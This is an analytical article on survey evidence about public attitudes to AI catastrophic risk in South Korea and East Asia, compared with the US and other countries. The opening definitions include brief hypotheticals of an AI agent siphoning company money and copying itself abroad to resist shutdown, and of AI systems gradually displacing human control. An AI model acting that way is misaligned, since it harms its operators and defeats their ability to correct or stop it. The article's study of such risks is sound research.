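# Public attitudes toward AI catastrophic risk in South Korea and East Asia

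## AI catastrophic risk and what surveys can measure about it

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Public opinion about it matters to any government that wants safety laws or an international agreement, because the public has to live with the drawbacks of such rules. Much of the research so far comes from the United States and Britain. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed that work in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and warned against applying its findings to other parts of the world. That warning applies to East Asia, which here means South Korea, Japan, China and Taiwan.

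A catastrophe can fall short of human extinction. For example, criminals could use an AI model to find weaknesses in the software of a national power grid and black out the country for three weeks in January. Hospitals might run out of fuel for their generators and tens of thousands of people might die before the country recovered.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that allows no recovery. It includes human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. For example, governments and companies could gradually hand their armies, factories and banks to AI systems because the systems do the work better. Decades later, the systems might pursue aims that nobody chose, and people might still be alive but unable to take back control. American pollsters have mostly asked about extinction, so a respondent who fears this outcome but expects humanity to survive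 it has no answer that fits well.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a company finds that its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has been moving money out of the company's accounts. The engineers try to shut it down, but it keeps running because it has already copied itself to servers abroad. The harm from loss of control can range from a nuisance to extinction.

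Members of the public seem to distinguish misuse from loss of control. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Four attitudes that surveys can measure

Worry is how concerned a respondent says they are about AI, for any reason. Risk belief is how likely they think a specific catastrophe is. Priority is how high they rank that danger against others. Policy support is whether they favour a specific rule, ideally after the pollster has told them its downsides. These categories follow a common division in attitude research, which Dreksler and colleagues use to distinguish what people think about something, how they feel about it and how they act.

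Ms Park, an invented respondent, is a 48-year-old translator in Busan. When a pollster asks how worried she is about AI, she says "very", because half her clients left last year. She puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at one in ten thousand and finds the question a bit silly. Asked for the country's two most important problems, she names house prices and pensions. But she supports a law that would make companies pass an independent safety test before they release a powerful model, even if Korean firms fall a year behind, because she doesn't trust the companies. A newspaper that had only her first answer might wrongly count her among the Koreans who fear an AI catastrophe.

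A US poll found a different mismatch, between expecting AI to cause human extinction and treating AI as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the poll, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. The two-issue limit could also contribute, since a voter who chooses prices and health care may well rank AI third.

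The word "concerned" can express worry, risk belief or both. In November 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI bringing about "the end of the human race on Earth". A respondent could answer "very concerned" because they thought this outcome was probable, or because they thought it was very unlikely but would be unbearable. The totals do not separate these reasons, so it is safest to treat every "how concerned" figure as a measure of worry.

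### Who answers

A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. The classic method is to dial random telephone numbers, which is how Quinnipiac reached 1,397 US adults for its poll of 19–23 March, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). For a quota sample, the pollster recruits people until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. These people are usually volunteers from an online panel, a standing pool of people who answer web questionnaires.

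Some online panels recruit at random, so knowing that a survey was conducted online is not enough to tell whether its sample was random. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses one of these panels (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The difference between probability and volunteer samples could matter more than usual in surveys about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys probably use AI more than other people do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults from a probability-based online panel. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. A volunteer panel with too many heavy users would understate pessimism about AI even if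 its ages and regions matched the census. The gap was much smaller on regulation, where 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little. A skewed panel should therefore distort estimates of worry more than estimates of policy support.

The margin of error that pollsters publish measures chance variation in who is sampled, not whether people who join a survey panel resemble those who don't. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 0.98/√*n*, or 2.7 percentage points for 1,320 people. Annenberg's figure is 3.5 because weighting the answers to match the population adds uncertainty. The same limitation applies to the polling company Public First's online survey of 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico, which had a margin of 2.2 points according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

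### Middle answers, wording and translation

Many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of five US surveys. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac reported no such middle category in September, and 53% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions differ in other ways too, but leaving out the middle answer is enough to turn a minority into a majority.

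Midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle answer whatever the question, and it distorts comparisons between countries when some have more of it than others. Suppose that the worried outnumber the hopeful by three to one in two countries, but 20% of people in country A choose the middle answer out of habit and 60% do in country B. A pollster will report that 60% are worried in A and 30% in B, though underlying opinion is the same. The ratio of worried to hopeful is still three to one in both, so it is safer to compare, provided that the people in the middle came from both sides in proportion to their size. This example does not show whether such habits explain any of the gap between East Asia and English-speaking countries.

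The format of the answers also matters. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about concern and excitement separately in its March poll, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI while 35% were excited. Within two weeks, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 US adult citizens a list of feelings and let them tick as many as they liked. 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% ticked "cautious". The 33-point gap in concern is not good evidence that public opinion changed between the two polls.

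Gallup ran into the same difficulty while preparing questions for more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused participants, who mostly had chatbots in mind. A choice between "hopeful" and "worried" also failed, because people wanted to give both answers; one woman in India put herself at 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup switched to separate yes/no questions about each feeling. None of the four countries is in East Asia, so the interviews don't show how the questions work in Korean, Japanese or Chinese.

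Translating survey questions requires further choices, because English "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to alarm, while Korean has several words for that range. *Geokjeong* (걱정) is everyday worry, *buran* (불안) is closer to anxiety, and *uryeo* (우려) is a formal word for apprehension used in newspapers and official statements. In a poll of 1,206 US adults by the broadcaster CNN and the research firm SSRS on 16–17 September 2026, nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Kim (2026), in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, reported this to Korean readers with *uryeo* for "concerned" and *gidae* (기대) for "excited". But *gidae* means expectation or hope, and a person can expect a lot from a technology without being excited about it. A Korean questionnaire using that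 pair might well get more positive answers than the English one, though this is a guess, because Kim's news story contains no test of how Koreans answer.

A news report can change the meaning of a survey answer even when both are in English. Song (2026), in *Are You Worried Too?*, wrote for the Korea Daily in Los Angeles that 88% of the same respondents "expressed fear", but they had said they were more concerned than excited.

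### The English-speaking baseline in 2026

The table gives at least one American figure for each attitude, and an Australian one from the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Quoted words come from the pollsters or from reports of their polls; the rest is paraphrase. The pollsters asked about different things, offered different answer choices and reached different groups of people, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

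| Attitude | Question | Answer | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI in general | Pew Research Center: how does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June |
| Worry about extinction | Quinnipiac University: how concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | US adults, results of 30 September |
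| Risk belief | Anadolu Agency, on the Public First poll: how large is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September |
| Risk belief | Jain: is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June |
| Priority | Jain: which are your top two issues? | 6% include AI | The same voters |
| Policy support | Quinnipiac University: should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose | US adults, results of 30 September |
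| Balance of risk and benefit | Lowy Institute: "Weighing up the potential benefits and risks of AI", which is greater? | 64% risks, 34% benefits | Australians, 2026 |

Quinnipiac's 73% is the figure most likely to appear in a headline about existential risk, but the question's wording is weak, since many things "could potentially threaten" survival. YouGov's stronger wording, about AI causing the end of humanity, produces lower figures. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern in 2026 at 61% among American liberals and 44% among conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023, so of the two groups only liberals became more concerned. Pew's measure of general worry has hardly changed since 2023, when it was also 52%, so worry about AI and worry about extinction can evidently change separately.

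The two figures for risk belief, 63% and 27%, can both be accurate, because a "moderate" risk can be far short of a likely one. Fewer people chose Public First's stronger options, with 20% choosing "significant" and 17% "almost certain". Timing may also explain some of the difference. Public First did its fieldwork in mid-September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had called for slower development, while Jain's poll dates from the spring. Neither pollster reports a numerical probability, and the 17% is hard to interpret, because people who were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would presumably talk about it far more than people do.

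How much priority people give AI depends heavily on whether they have to choose between issues. When Jain asked people to rank issues, AI hardly featured. When CNN asked registered voters to rate them instead, 64% said AI and data centres would be a very important factor in the November elections, according to Kim. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers allow a comparison between safety and the usual arguments for speed, but they don't show how AI ranks against the government's other responsibilities.

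Unlike most such questions, the one that found 86% support for safety standards included a downside, slower development. But 64% of the adults in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too fast, and for them slowing down is a benefit, so the result is weak evidence that they would give anything up. Support is lower for stricter measures. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found Americans in favour of slowing development and against stopping it. Annenberg asked more simply whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, too much or about the right amount, and 68% said too little.

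The Australian question fits none of the four attitudes neatly. It covers every risk at once, and the Lowy Institute's own commentary mentions job losses and deepfakes (faked images, video or audio) but not extinction. The question offered no middle answer, and the share who put risks above benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64%. *UK Compass*, a British study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, describes overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI, but this does not show that the British expect a catastrophe. American or Australian percentages can be fairly compared with Korean ones only where a pollster has asked the same question, with the same answer options, in both countries.

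## Worry and optimism about AI compared across countries

Several polling organisations have asked the same questions about AI in dozens of countries. On the most general questions, South Koreans, Japanese and Chinese tend to be less worried than Americans, often by a wide margin. But the three also differ a good deal from each other. Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic in the world, while most South Koreans have mixed feelings. South Koreans are also among the most likely anywhere to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

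### Which countries the surveys cover

Survey coverage is patchiest for China and Taiwan. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published by the opinion research firm GlobeScan in May 2026, compares 33 markets, including South Korea, Japan, China and (listed separately) Hong Kong, but not Taiwan. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers 29 countries, including South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but not China. It uses data from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask people in their own countries the same set of questions.

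Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including South Korea and Japan but not China or Taiwan. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on Pew's survey a year later, which expanded to 37 countries and again included South Korea and Japan. Two news summaries of the later survey, TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) and the Russian news agency АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), give no figures for China or Taiwan.

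*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in a yearly survey series by the market research company Ipsos, covers 32 countries. Chinese results from the 2025 round appear in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly collection of data on AI. According to a footnote in the report, Ipsos supplied these results but may not have published them itself. Taiwan is absent from Stanford's country chart. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the results Gallup and Microsoft have released so far, which cover 37 countries, including China, out of a planned 140.

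Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third included AI development, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll is one of the few international measures of how AI ranks among people's concerns, but Japan is the only East Asian country in it, so it cannot be used to compare South Korea with its neighbors.

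| Survey | What people were asked about AI | Fieldwork and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Microsoft, described by Diego-Rosell | Whether AI will mostly help people in their country; separate yes/no questions on feelings | 2026 World Poll; 37 countries released in September 2026 |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both | January–April 2025; 28,333 adults outside the US; by phone in South Korea and Japan |
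| Pew, 2026, described by Lippert | The same, and whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs over 20 years | 37 countries; published 17 September 2026 |
| Ipsos, 2025 round, described by Stanford HAI | Whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and that these make them nervous | 21 March–4 April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries |
| GlobeScan | How serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are | July–August 2025; 31,960 people online |
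| ISSP, described by Bautista and colleagues | How worried they are that machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many human jobs within 10 years | Late 2022 to early 2026; about 42,000 adults; methods vary by country |

### General feelings about AI

Gallup found that 93% of people in China expect AI mostly to help people in their country, compared with 36% of Americans. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI are more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. The exceptions are the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worry is also high in Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Malta, and that it "appears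 to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though Egypt and Palestine don't fit that description. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who are already under strain may let their general mood affect their answers about AI, but the data can't show how much.

Gallup's attitude figures leave out people who have never heard of AI, about a fifth of adults in the median country, because interviewers skip those questions for them (Lau and Nugroho). *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a wire story in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that a median of 57% of adults have never used AI. (Gault reports that a median of 43% use AI daily, but this is probably the share who have ever used it, since the two numbers add up to 100.) If about 80% of adults know of AI and 43% have used it, nearly half the people answering the attitude questions in a typical country have never tried it. This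 is a rough calculation, because the medians may come from different countries.

Ipsos also found that 84% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, according to Developments Today's *A widening global split over artificial intelligence*, which takes the numbers from Stanford's research. The excitement in China probably reflects more than a habit of agreeing with pollsters' statements, though that habit may be more common there. Such a habit would also raise the number who agree that AI makes them nervous, and Stanford HAI puts nervousness in China below 50%. Ipsos's 2026 round found excitement and nervousness almost equally common across its 32 countries, often in the same people. Ipsos adds that attitudes have changed little since 2023, so the 2025 country figures are probably still a fair guide.

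The Chinese percentages may be too high for other reasons. People who answer online surveys in emerging economies tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population, as Stanford HAI warns about another international survey. Some respondents may also give answers they don't believe because their true ones seem unsafe or unwelcome (preference falsification). Neither problem alone seems likely to account for the 57-point gap, though nobody has measured how much either contributes.

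In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in any country, compared with 50% of Americans. Another 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited. That was the most common answer in 15 of the countries, but South Korea's share was well above the median of 42%. The median share was 34% for "mainly concerned" and 16% for "mainly excited". "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

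Because so many South Koreans chose the middle option, midpoint responding is an obvious possible explanation for their gap with the United States. The 2026 results allow a rough test of whether it could explain the whole gap. АПН reports that 21% of South Koreans were mainly excited. If every other South Korean, including those who gave no answer, was actually more concerned than excited, the concerned would outnumber the excited by 79 to 21, or 3.8 to one. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a ratio of 52 to 9, or 5.8 to one, among Americans. If Americans in the middle lean the same way as the rest, South Koreans would be less concerned than Americans even under this implausible assumption. Midpoint responding may well exaggerate the gap, then, but it can't have created all of it.

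Reports on Pew's 2026 survey differ on whether more South Koreans are mainly excited or mainly concerned about AI. TechSpot says Israel is the only country where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned. АПН also puts South Korea, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh in that group. Both could be right if excitement's lead in South Korea is too small for Pew to count as statistically reliable. Either way, about as many South Koreans are mainly excited as mainly concerned.

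GlobeScan allows the most direct comparison between Japan, South Korea and China, but it has published figures only for Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards). In this group, 12% in Japan, 13% in China and 21% in South Korea called the dangers of AI a "very serious" problem. The shares were higher in English-speaking countries, at 27% in Canada, 30% in the United Kingdom, 34% in Australia and 40% in the United States.

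These figures cover only Gen Z, so they don't represent whole populations. In most countries in Pew's 2025 survey, adults over 50 were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI than those under 35, by 59% to 18% in Greece. The samples are also small. GlobeScan polled an average of about 970 people per market, so if a fifth were Gen Z, each percentage comes from fewer than 200 people. With samples that size, the difference between South Korea and Japan is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the difference between either country and the United States is far larger. The figures also exclude people who answered "somewhat serious", which can include those who think the dangers are real but prefer moderate language. If that preference is more common in Japan than in the United States, the gap in actual worry is smaller than it looks.

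### Jobs and inequality

The contrast between East Asian calm and American worry mostly disappears when pollsters ask about work. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. Only Australians were as pessimistic. The United States came next at 71%, followed by the United Kingdom and Canada at 61%. Across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure.

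South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), followed by Australians (52%) and Americans (46%), according to АПН. South Korea therefore had the most pessimistic economic expectations in 2026, despite having the lowest general concern in 2025. General concern may have risen in the meantime, but 21% of South Koreans were still mainly excited about AI, so there is no sign that they have come to resemble Americans.

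People who have heard a lot about AI also seem to combine excitement with worry about jobs. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But TechSpot reports that across the countries in the 2026 survey, people who know more about AI are also more worried about what it will do to jobs.

Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports a survey that asked adults who use the internet about their own jobs. About two thirds of South Koreans agreed that AI might replace their job, as did about half of Chinese and half of Americans. The similarity between China and the United States is striking because they differ widely on nearly every general question. People in China can apparently expect AI to help the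 country and still think it might take their own job. The word "might" probably raises all these figures, since people could agree even if they thought losing their job was only a possibility. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 56% across the countries surveyed said AI was not likely to replace their current job within five years.

In the ISSP survey, about 60% of adults in the average country were very or somewhat worried that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. The figure was about 43% in Finland, 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines. Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking the many countries near the middle, where the differences are small.

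People can worry about jobs without expecting AI to reduce them. The Philippines has the highest job worry in the ISSP data, yet in Pew's survey more Filipinos said they were not sure what AI would do to jobs than said it would reduce them. The two surveys used different time spans and took place at different times, which may explain part of this, but uncertainty can itself be a reason to worry. Many South Koreans may show the opposite pattern, expecting fewer jobs without letting this dominate how they feel about AI in general.

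### Japan and South Korea beside China

According to Ipsos's regional summary of its 2026 results, people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about AI and more likely to think its benefits exceed its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. The averages may be accurate, but the optimism reported for Asia as a whole does not describe East Asia well.

China and Indonesia had the two highest levels of excitement about AI in Ipsos's 2025 survey. In China, 78% of respondents expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% across all countries. Stanford HAI lists China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore as countries with more positive expectations about AI's effect on jobs. Much of the evidence for Asian optimism therefore comes from China and Southeast Asia.

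South Korea only partly fits this pattern. Its people are much less worried about AI than Americans, and only 16% are mainly concerned. But the typical South Korean has mixed feelings about AI in daily life, and three in four expect it to lead to job losses, so the low level of concern shouldn't be read as enthusiasm.

The low share of young people in Japan who see very serious dangers in AI is evidence of calm, not excitement, since a person who rarely thinks about AI could give the same answer as one who loves it. In the ISSP survey, Japanese and South Korean respondents were consistently more comfortable than those in the average country with riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them. This is a stronger sign of a positive attitude than the GlobeScan figure, but it concerns only two machines and is weak evidence of attitudes toward chatbots. Young people's calm about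 chatbots may not last, since АПН lists Japan among the countries where young people's concern about AI in daily life has risen most noticeably.

Experience with AI at work also differs across the three countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the results, more than 80% of employees in China said they regularly use AI at work, while employees in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least employer support for learning about AI. These answers are more about workplaces than attitudes, but they are a reason to doubt that people in the three countries judge AI from similar experience.

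Region is an even poorer guide to alarm about AI outside East Asia. In GlobeScan's data, Asian countries span the full range of alarm among young people, from Thailand and Japan, which share the lowest level, to India, which shares the highest with the United States, at 40%. Indonesia is at 39%. In Europe, Italy (13%) and the Netherlands (16%) are close to China. The high Indonesian figure is especially hard to reconcile with the usual account, because Indonesians are also among the most excited people in the Ipsos survey. Young Indonesians may be both excited and alarmed, or people there may choose the strongest answer more freely in both surveys.

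### How much of the variation lies between countries

Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to job loss, driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest is between people who live in the same country. This is compatible with large gaps between countries, such as a worried share of 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines.

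If two randomly chosen Finns were asked whether they are worried about AI and jobs, they would give different answers about 49% of the time. A random Finn and a random Filipino would disagree only slightly more often, 54% of the time, although their countries are at opposite ends of the ranking. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether two people will agree, but a much better guide to the result of a national vote, which the worried would lose in Finland and win easily in the Philippines.

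To estimate the share, Bautista and colleagues used a multilevel logistic model without any explanatory variables. In a model of this kind, each country has a number that raises or lowers the odds that a person there is worried. The variance of these numbers, written σ², measures how much countries differ. The usual formula for the share of variation between countries, called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), is

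ICC = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance that a logistic model assigns to differences between individuals. An ICC of 6% gives a σ² of about 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.46. In a country where 60% are worried, the log-odds of being worried are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.87, which corresponds to 70% worried, and subtracting one gives −0.05, or 49%. Roughly two thirds of countries should fall within this range. A share that sounds negligible is thus enough to put one country just under half and another at 70%.

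Surveys can detect gaps between countries because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. The ISSP data cover about 1,400 adults per country. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a 20-point difference between two countries is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 5 to 7% could understate how much settled opinion differs between countries, because some of the variation between individuals is noise. A respondent might misread the scale, for example, or answer differently a week later. If half of the variation between individuals were noise, removing it would raise a 6% share to about 11%.

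Other problems could make the measured differences between countries too large. Fieldwork took place at different times in different countries, between late 2022 and early 2026, and opinion can change a lot in that time. In the United States, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center. Two countries with the same opinions could appear 14 points apart only because one was surveyed a year earlier. Differences in translation would also appear as differences between countries.

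The share of variance explained by nationality depends on the question and on which countries are included. The ISSP data omit China, the East Asian country that differs most from the United States on general optimism. If Gallup had polled only China and the United States, with equal numbers of people in each, nationality would account for about 35% of the variance in whether people expect AI mostly to help their country. This pair was chosen to be extreme, and adding China to the ISSP's 29 countries would probably change the overall share little. But the 5 to 7% figure is not evidence that Chinese and American opinion hardly differ.

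The finding seems about right for South Korea. The difference in excitement between South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI and those who had heard a little was 20 points, while the difference between South Koreans and Americans as a whole was at most 13 points in the same year. How much a person knows about AI is therefore a better predictor of their view than which of the two countries they live in.

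### Why these answers do not measure belief in catastrophe

None of these questions is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. GlobeScan comes closest with "the dangers of artificial intelligence", but each respondent decides which dangers to consider. GlobeScan interprets the answers mostly in terms of jobs and economic prospects. Pew asks about daily life, Ipsos about products and services, and the ISSP about work, cars and surgery.

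Gallup's questions are even further removed from catastrophic risk. Lau and Nugroho explain that the final questionnaire defines AI by its most common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country know. This makes answers easier to compare, but a respondent who has just heard a description of a chatbot is unlikely to think about losing control of a far more powerful system. Someone among the 93% in China who expect AI mostly to help could also believe, without contradiction, that it has a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster.

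The yes/no questions about feelings also combine very different fears. In Gallup's test interviews, one South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee. He was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". On the final questionnaire, he could answer yes to "worried", and so could someone concerned only about jobs.

South Koreans had the lowest general concern about AI of any country in Pew's 2025 survey, but a year later they tied with Australians for the most pessimistic view of its effect on jobs. Since general concern is a poor guide even to their fears about work, which they can already compare with their own experience, there is little reason to use it as a guide to their beliefs about human extinction.

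## Whether people in East Asia believe AI could end or overpower humanity

Pollsters seldom ask directly about an AI catastrophe. Ready Research's online catalogue, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, lists 1,785 survey questions about AI from 50 countries. It puts only 33 of them under extinction, catastrophic risk or loss of control, compared with 161 under general feelings toward AI.

There are few survey results on this question from East Asia. People in South Korea and Japan have answered questions about loss of control and about whether preventing extinction should be a global priority. People in China have answered a single question about an AI that nobody can shut down, and about a thousand students at two Chinese universities have answered a longer set. There is no known survey in which a cross-section of adults in any of the four places estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

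Taiwan has no known survey question directly about AI ending or overpowering humanity, though one may exist in Chinese. The closest is in the World Risk Poll, which Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, runs in more than 140 countries. Respondents say whether they expect AI to mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. According to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*, fewer than 25% of people in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan expected mostly harm in 2019, compared with 9.4% in China and 47.7% in the United States. For the 2021 round, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2024) gives only regional results: 57% of people in Eastern Asia expected mostly help and 13% mostly harm. Like Gallup's similar question, this one cannot replace a question about extinction.

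### An AI that nobody can shut down

Each autumn Ipsos asks people in dozens of countries which events they think are likely in the coming year. Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) included the possibility that "a rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" would cause significant havoc, which is very close to loss of control. The table gives the answers from late 2024, along with the share who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2025.

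| Country | Rogue AI likely | Rogue AI unlikely | Neither answer | Asteroid likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 35% | 51% | 14% | 16% |
| United States | 34% | 46% | 20% | 19% |
| China | 32% | 61% | 7% | 17% |
| Great Britain | 27% | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| Japan | 21% | 52% | 27% | 9% |

South Koreans were as likely as Americans to expect a rogue AI, and Chinese people were slightly less likely to. A few months later, Pew found that Americans were three times as likely as South Koreans to be more concerned than excited about AI. Although South Koreans are calmer than Americans about AI in daily life, they don't seem to think loss of control is less likely.

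Only 21% of Japanese respondents thought a rogue AI likely, but more than a quarter called it neither likely nor unlikely. Among those who took a side, 29% thought it likely, compared with 41% in South Korea and 43% in the United States. Japanese respondents also tend to call disasters in general unlikely. Only 9% expected an asteroid strike, less than half the American share, and 32% expected a new pandemic, the lowest share in all 33 countries. Japanese respondents were 2.3 times as likely to expect a rogue AI as an asteroid strike, compared with 1.8 times for Americans. The asteroid comparison is crude, but Japan's low figure may reflect how people there answer questions about disasters as much as what they think about AI.

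The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because it fell by 16 points in a single year. In late 2023, 48% of Chinese respondents expected a rogue AI, well above the American 35%. Over the following year, the share expecting an asteroid also fell, by 19 points, as did the share expecting a new pandemic, by 12, and the share who said the year had been bad for them and their family, by 16. Either the general mood in China improved or Ipsos reached a different sort of respondent, so the fall isn't good evidence that experience with AI reassured people. A later figure might have helped, but China isn't among the 30 countries in Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025).

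The question covers only one year, so someone convinced that AI will escape human control in the 2030s should answer "unlikely". But respondents could answer "likely" without expecting a catastrophe, since "significant havoc" can mean something less serious. Ipsos mentioned the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world, and some respondents may have imagined something similar. Ipsos also prints the question in two versions, one about havoc "globally" and one about havoc in the respondent's own country. The difference would matter to a South Korean who expects havoc only in other countries.

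A year earlier, Ipsos had asked people in 30 countries to suppose that an AI-based defence system had escaped human control. Bricker (2023), in *World Affairs*, reports that 49% of South Koreans and 44% of Japanese were confident that their government could respond effectively, close to the 46% in the United States and 45% in Britain. These answers measure trust in government, because respondents were asked to assume the loss of control.

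In the same Ipsos survey, 77% of South Koreans were worried about AI-powered hacking that could damage critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies, compared with 76% of people in the United States, 73% in Britain and 69% in Japan. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 South Koreans, so the one-point difference from the United States is too small to be meaningful. But the sample is large enough to rule out a gap close to the 34 points that separated the two countries on Pew's question about general concern.

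### Whether preventing extinction should be a global priority

In October 2023 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed people in nine countries for the British government, including about 1,140 each in South Korea and Japan. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports how many agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording is based on a statement that hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023.

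In Deltapoll's survey, 56% of South Koreans agreed, a higher share than in any other country polled, including the US and Britain. Germany had the lowest share, at 40%, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that South Koreans dismiss existential risk, because Deltapoll asked the same question in every country in the same week.

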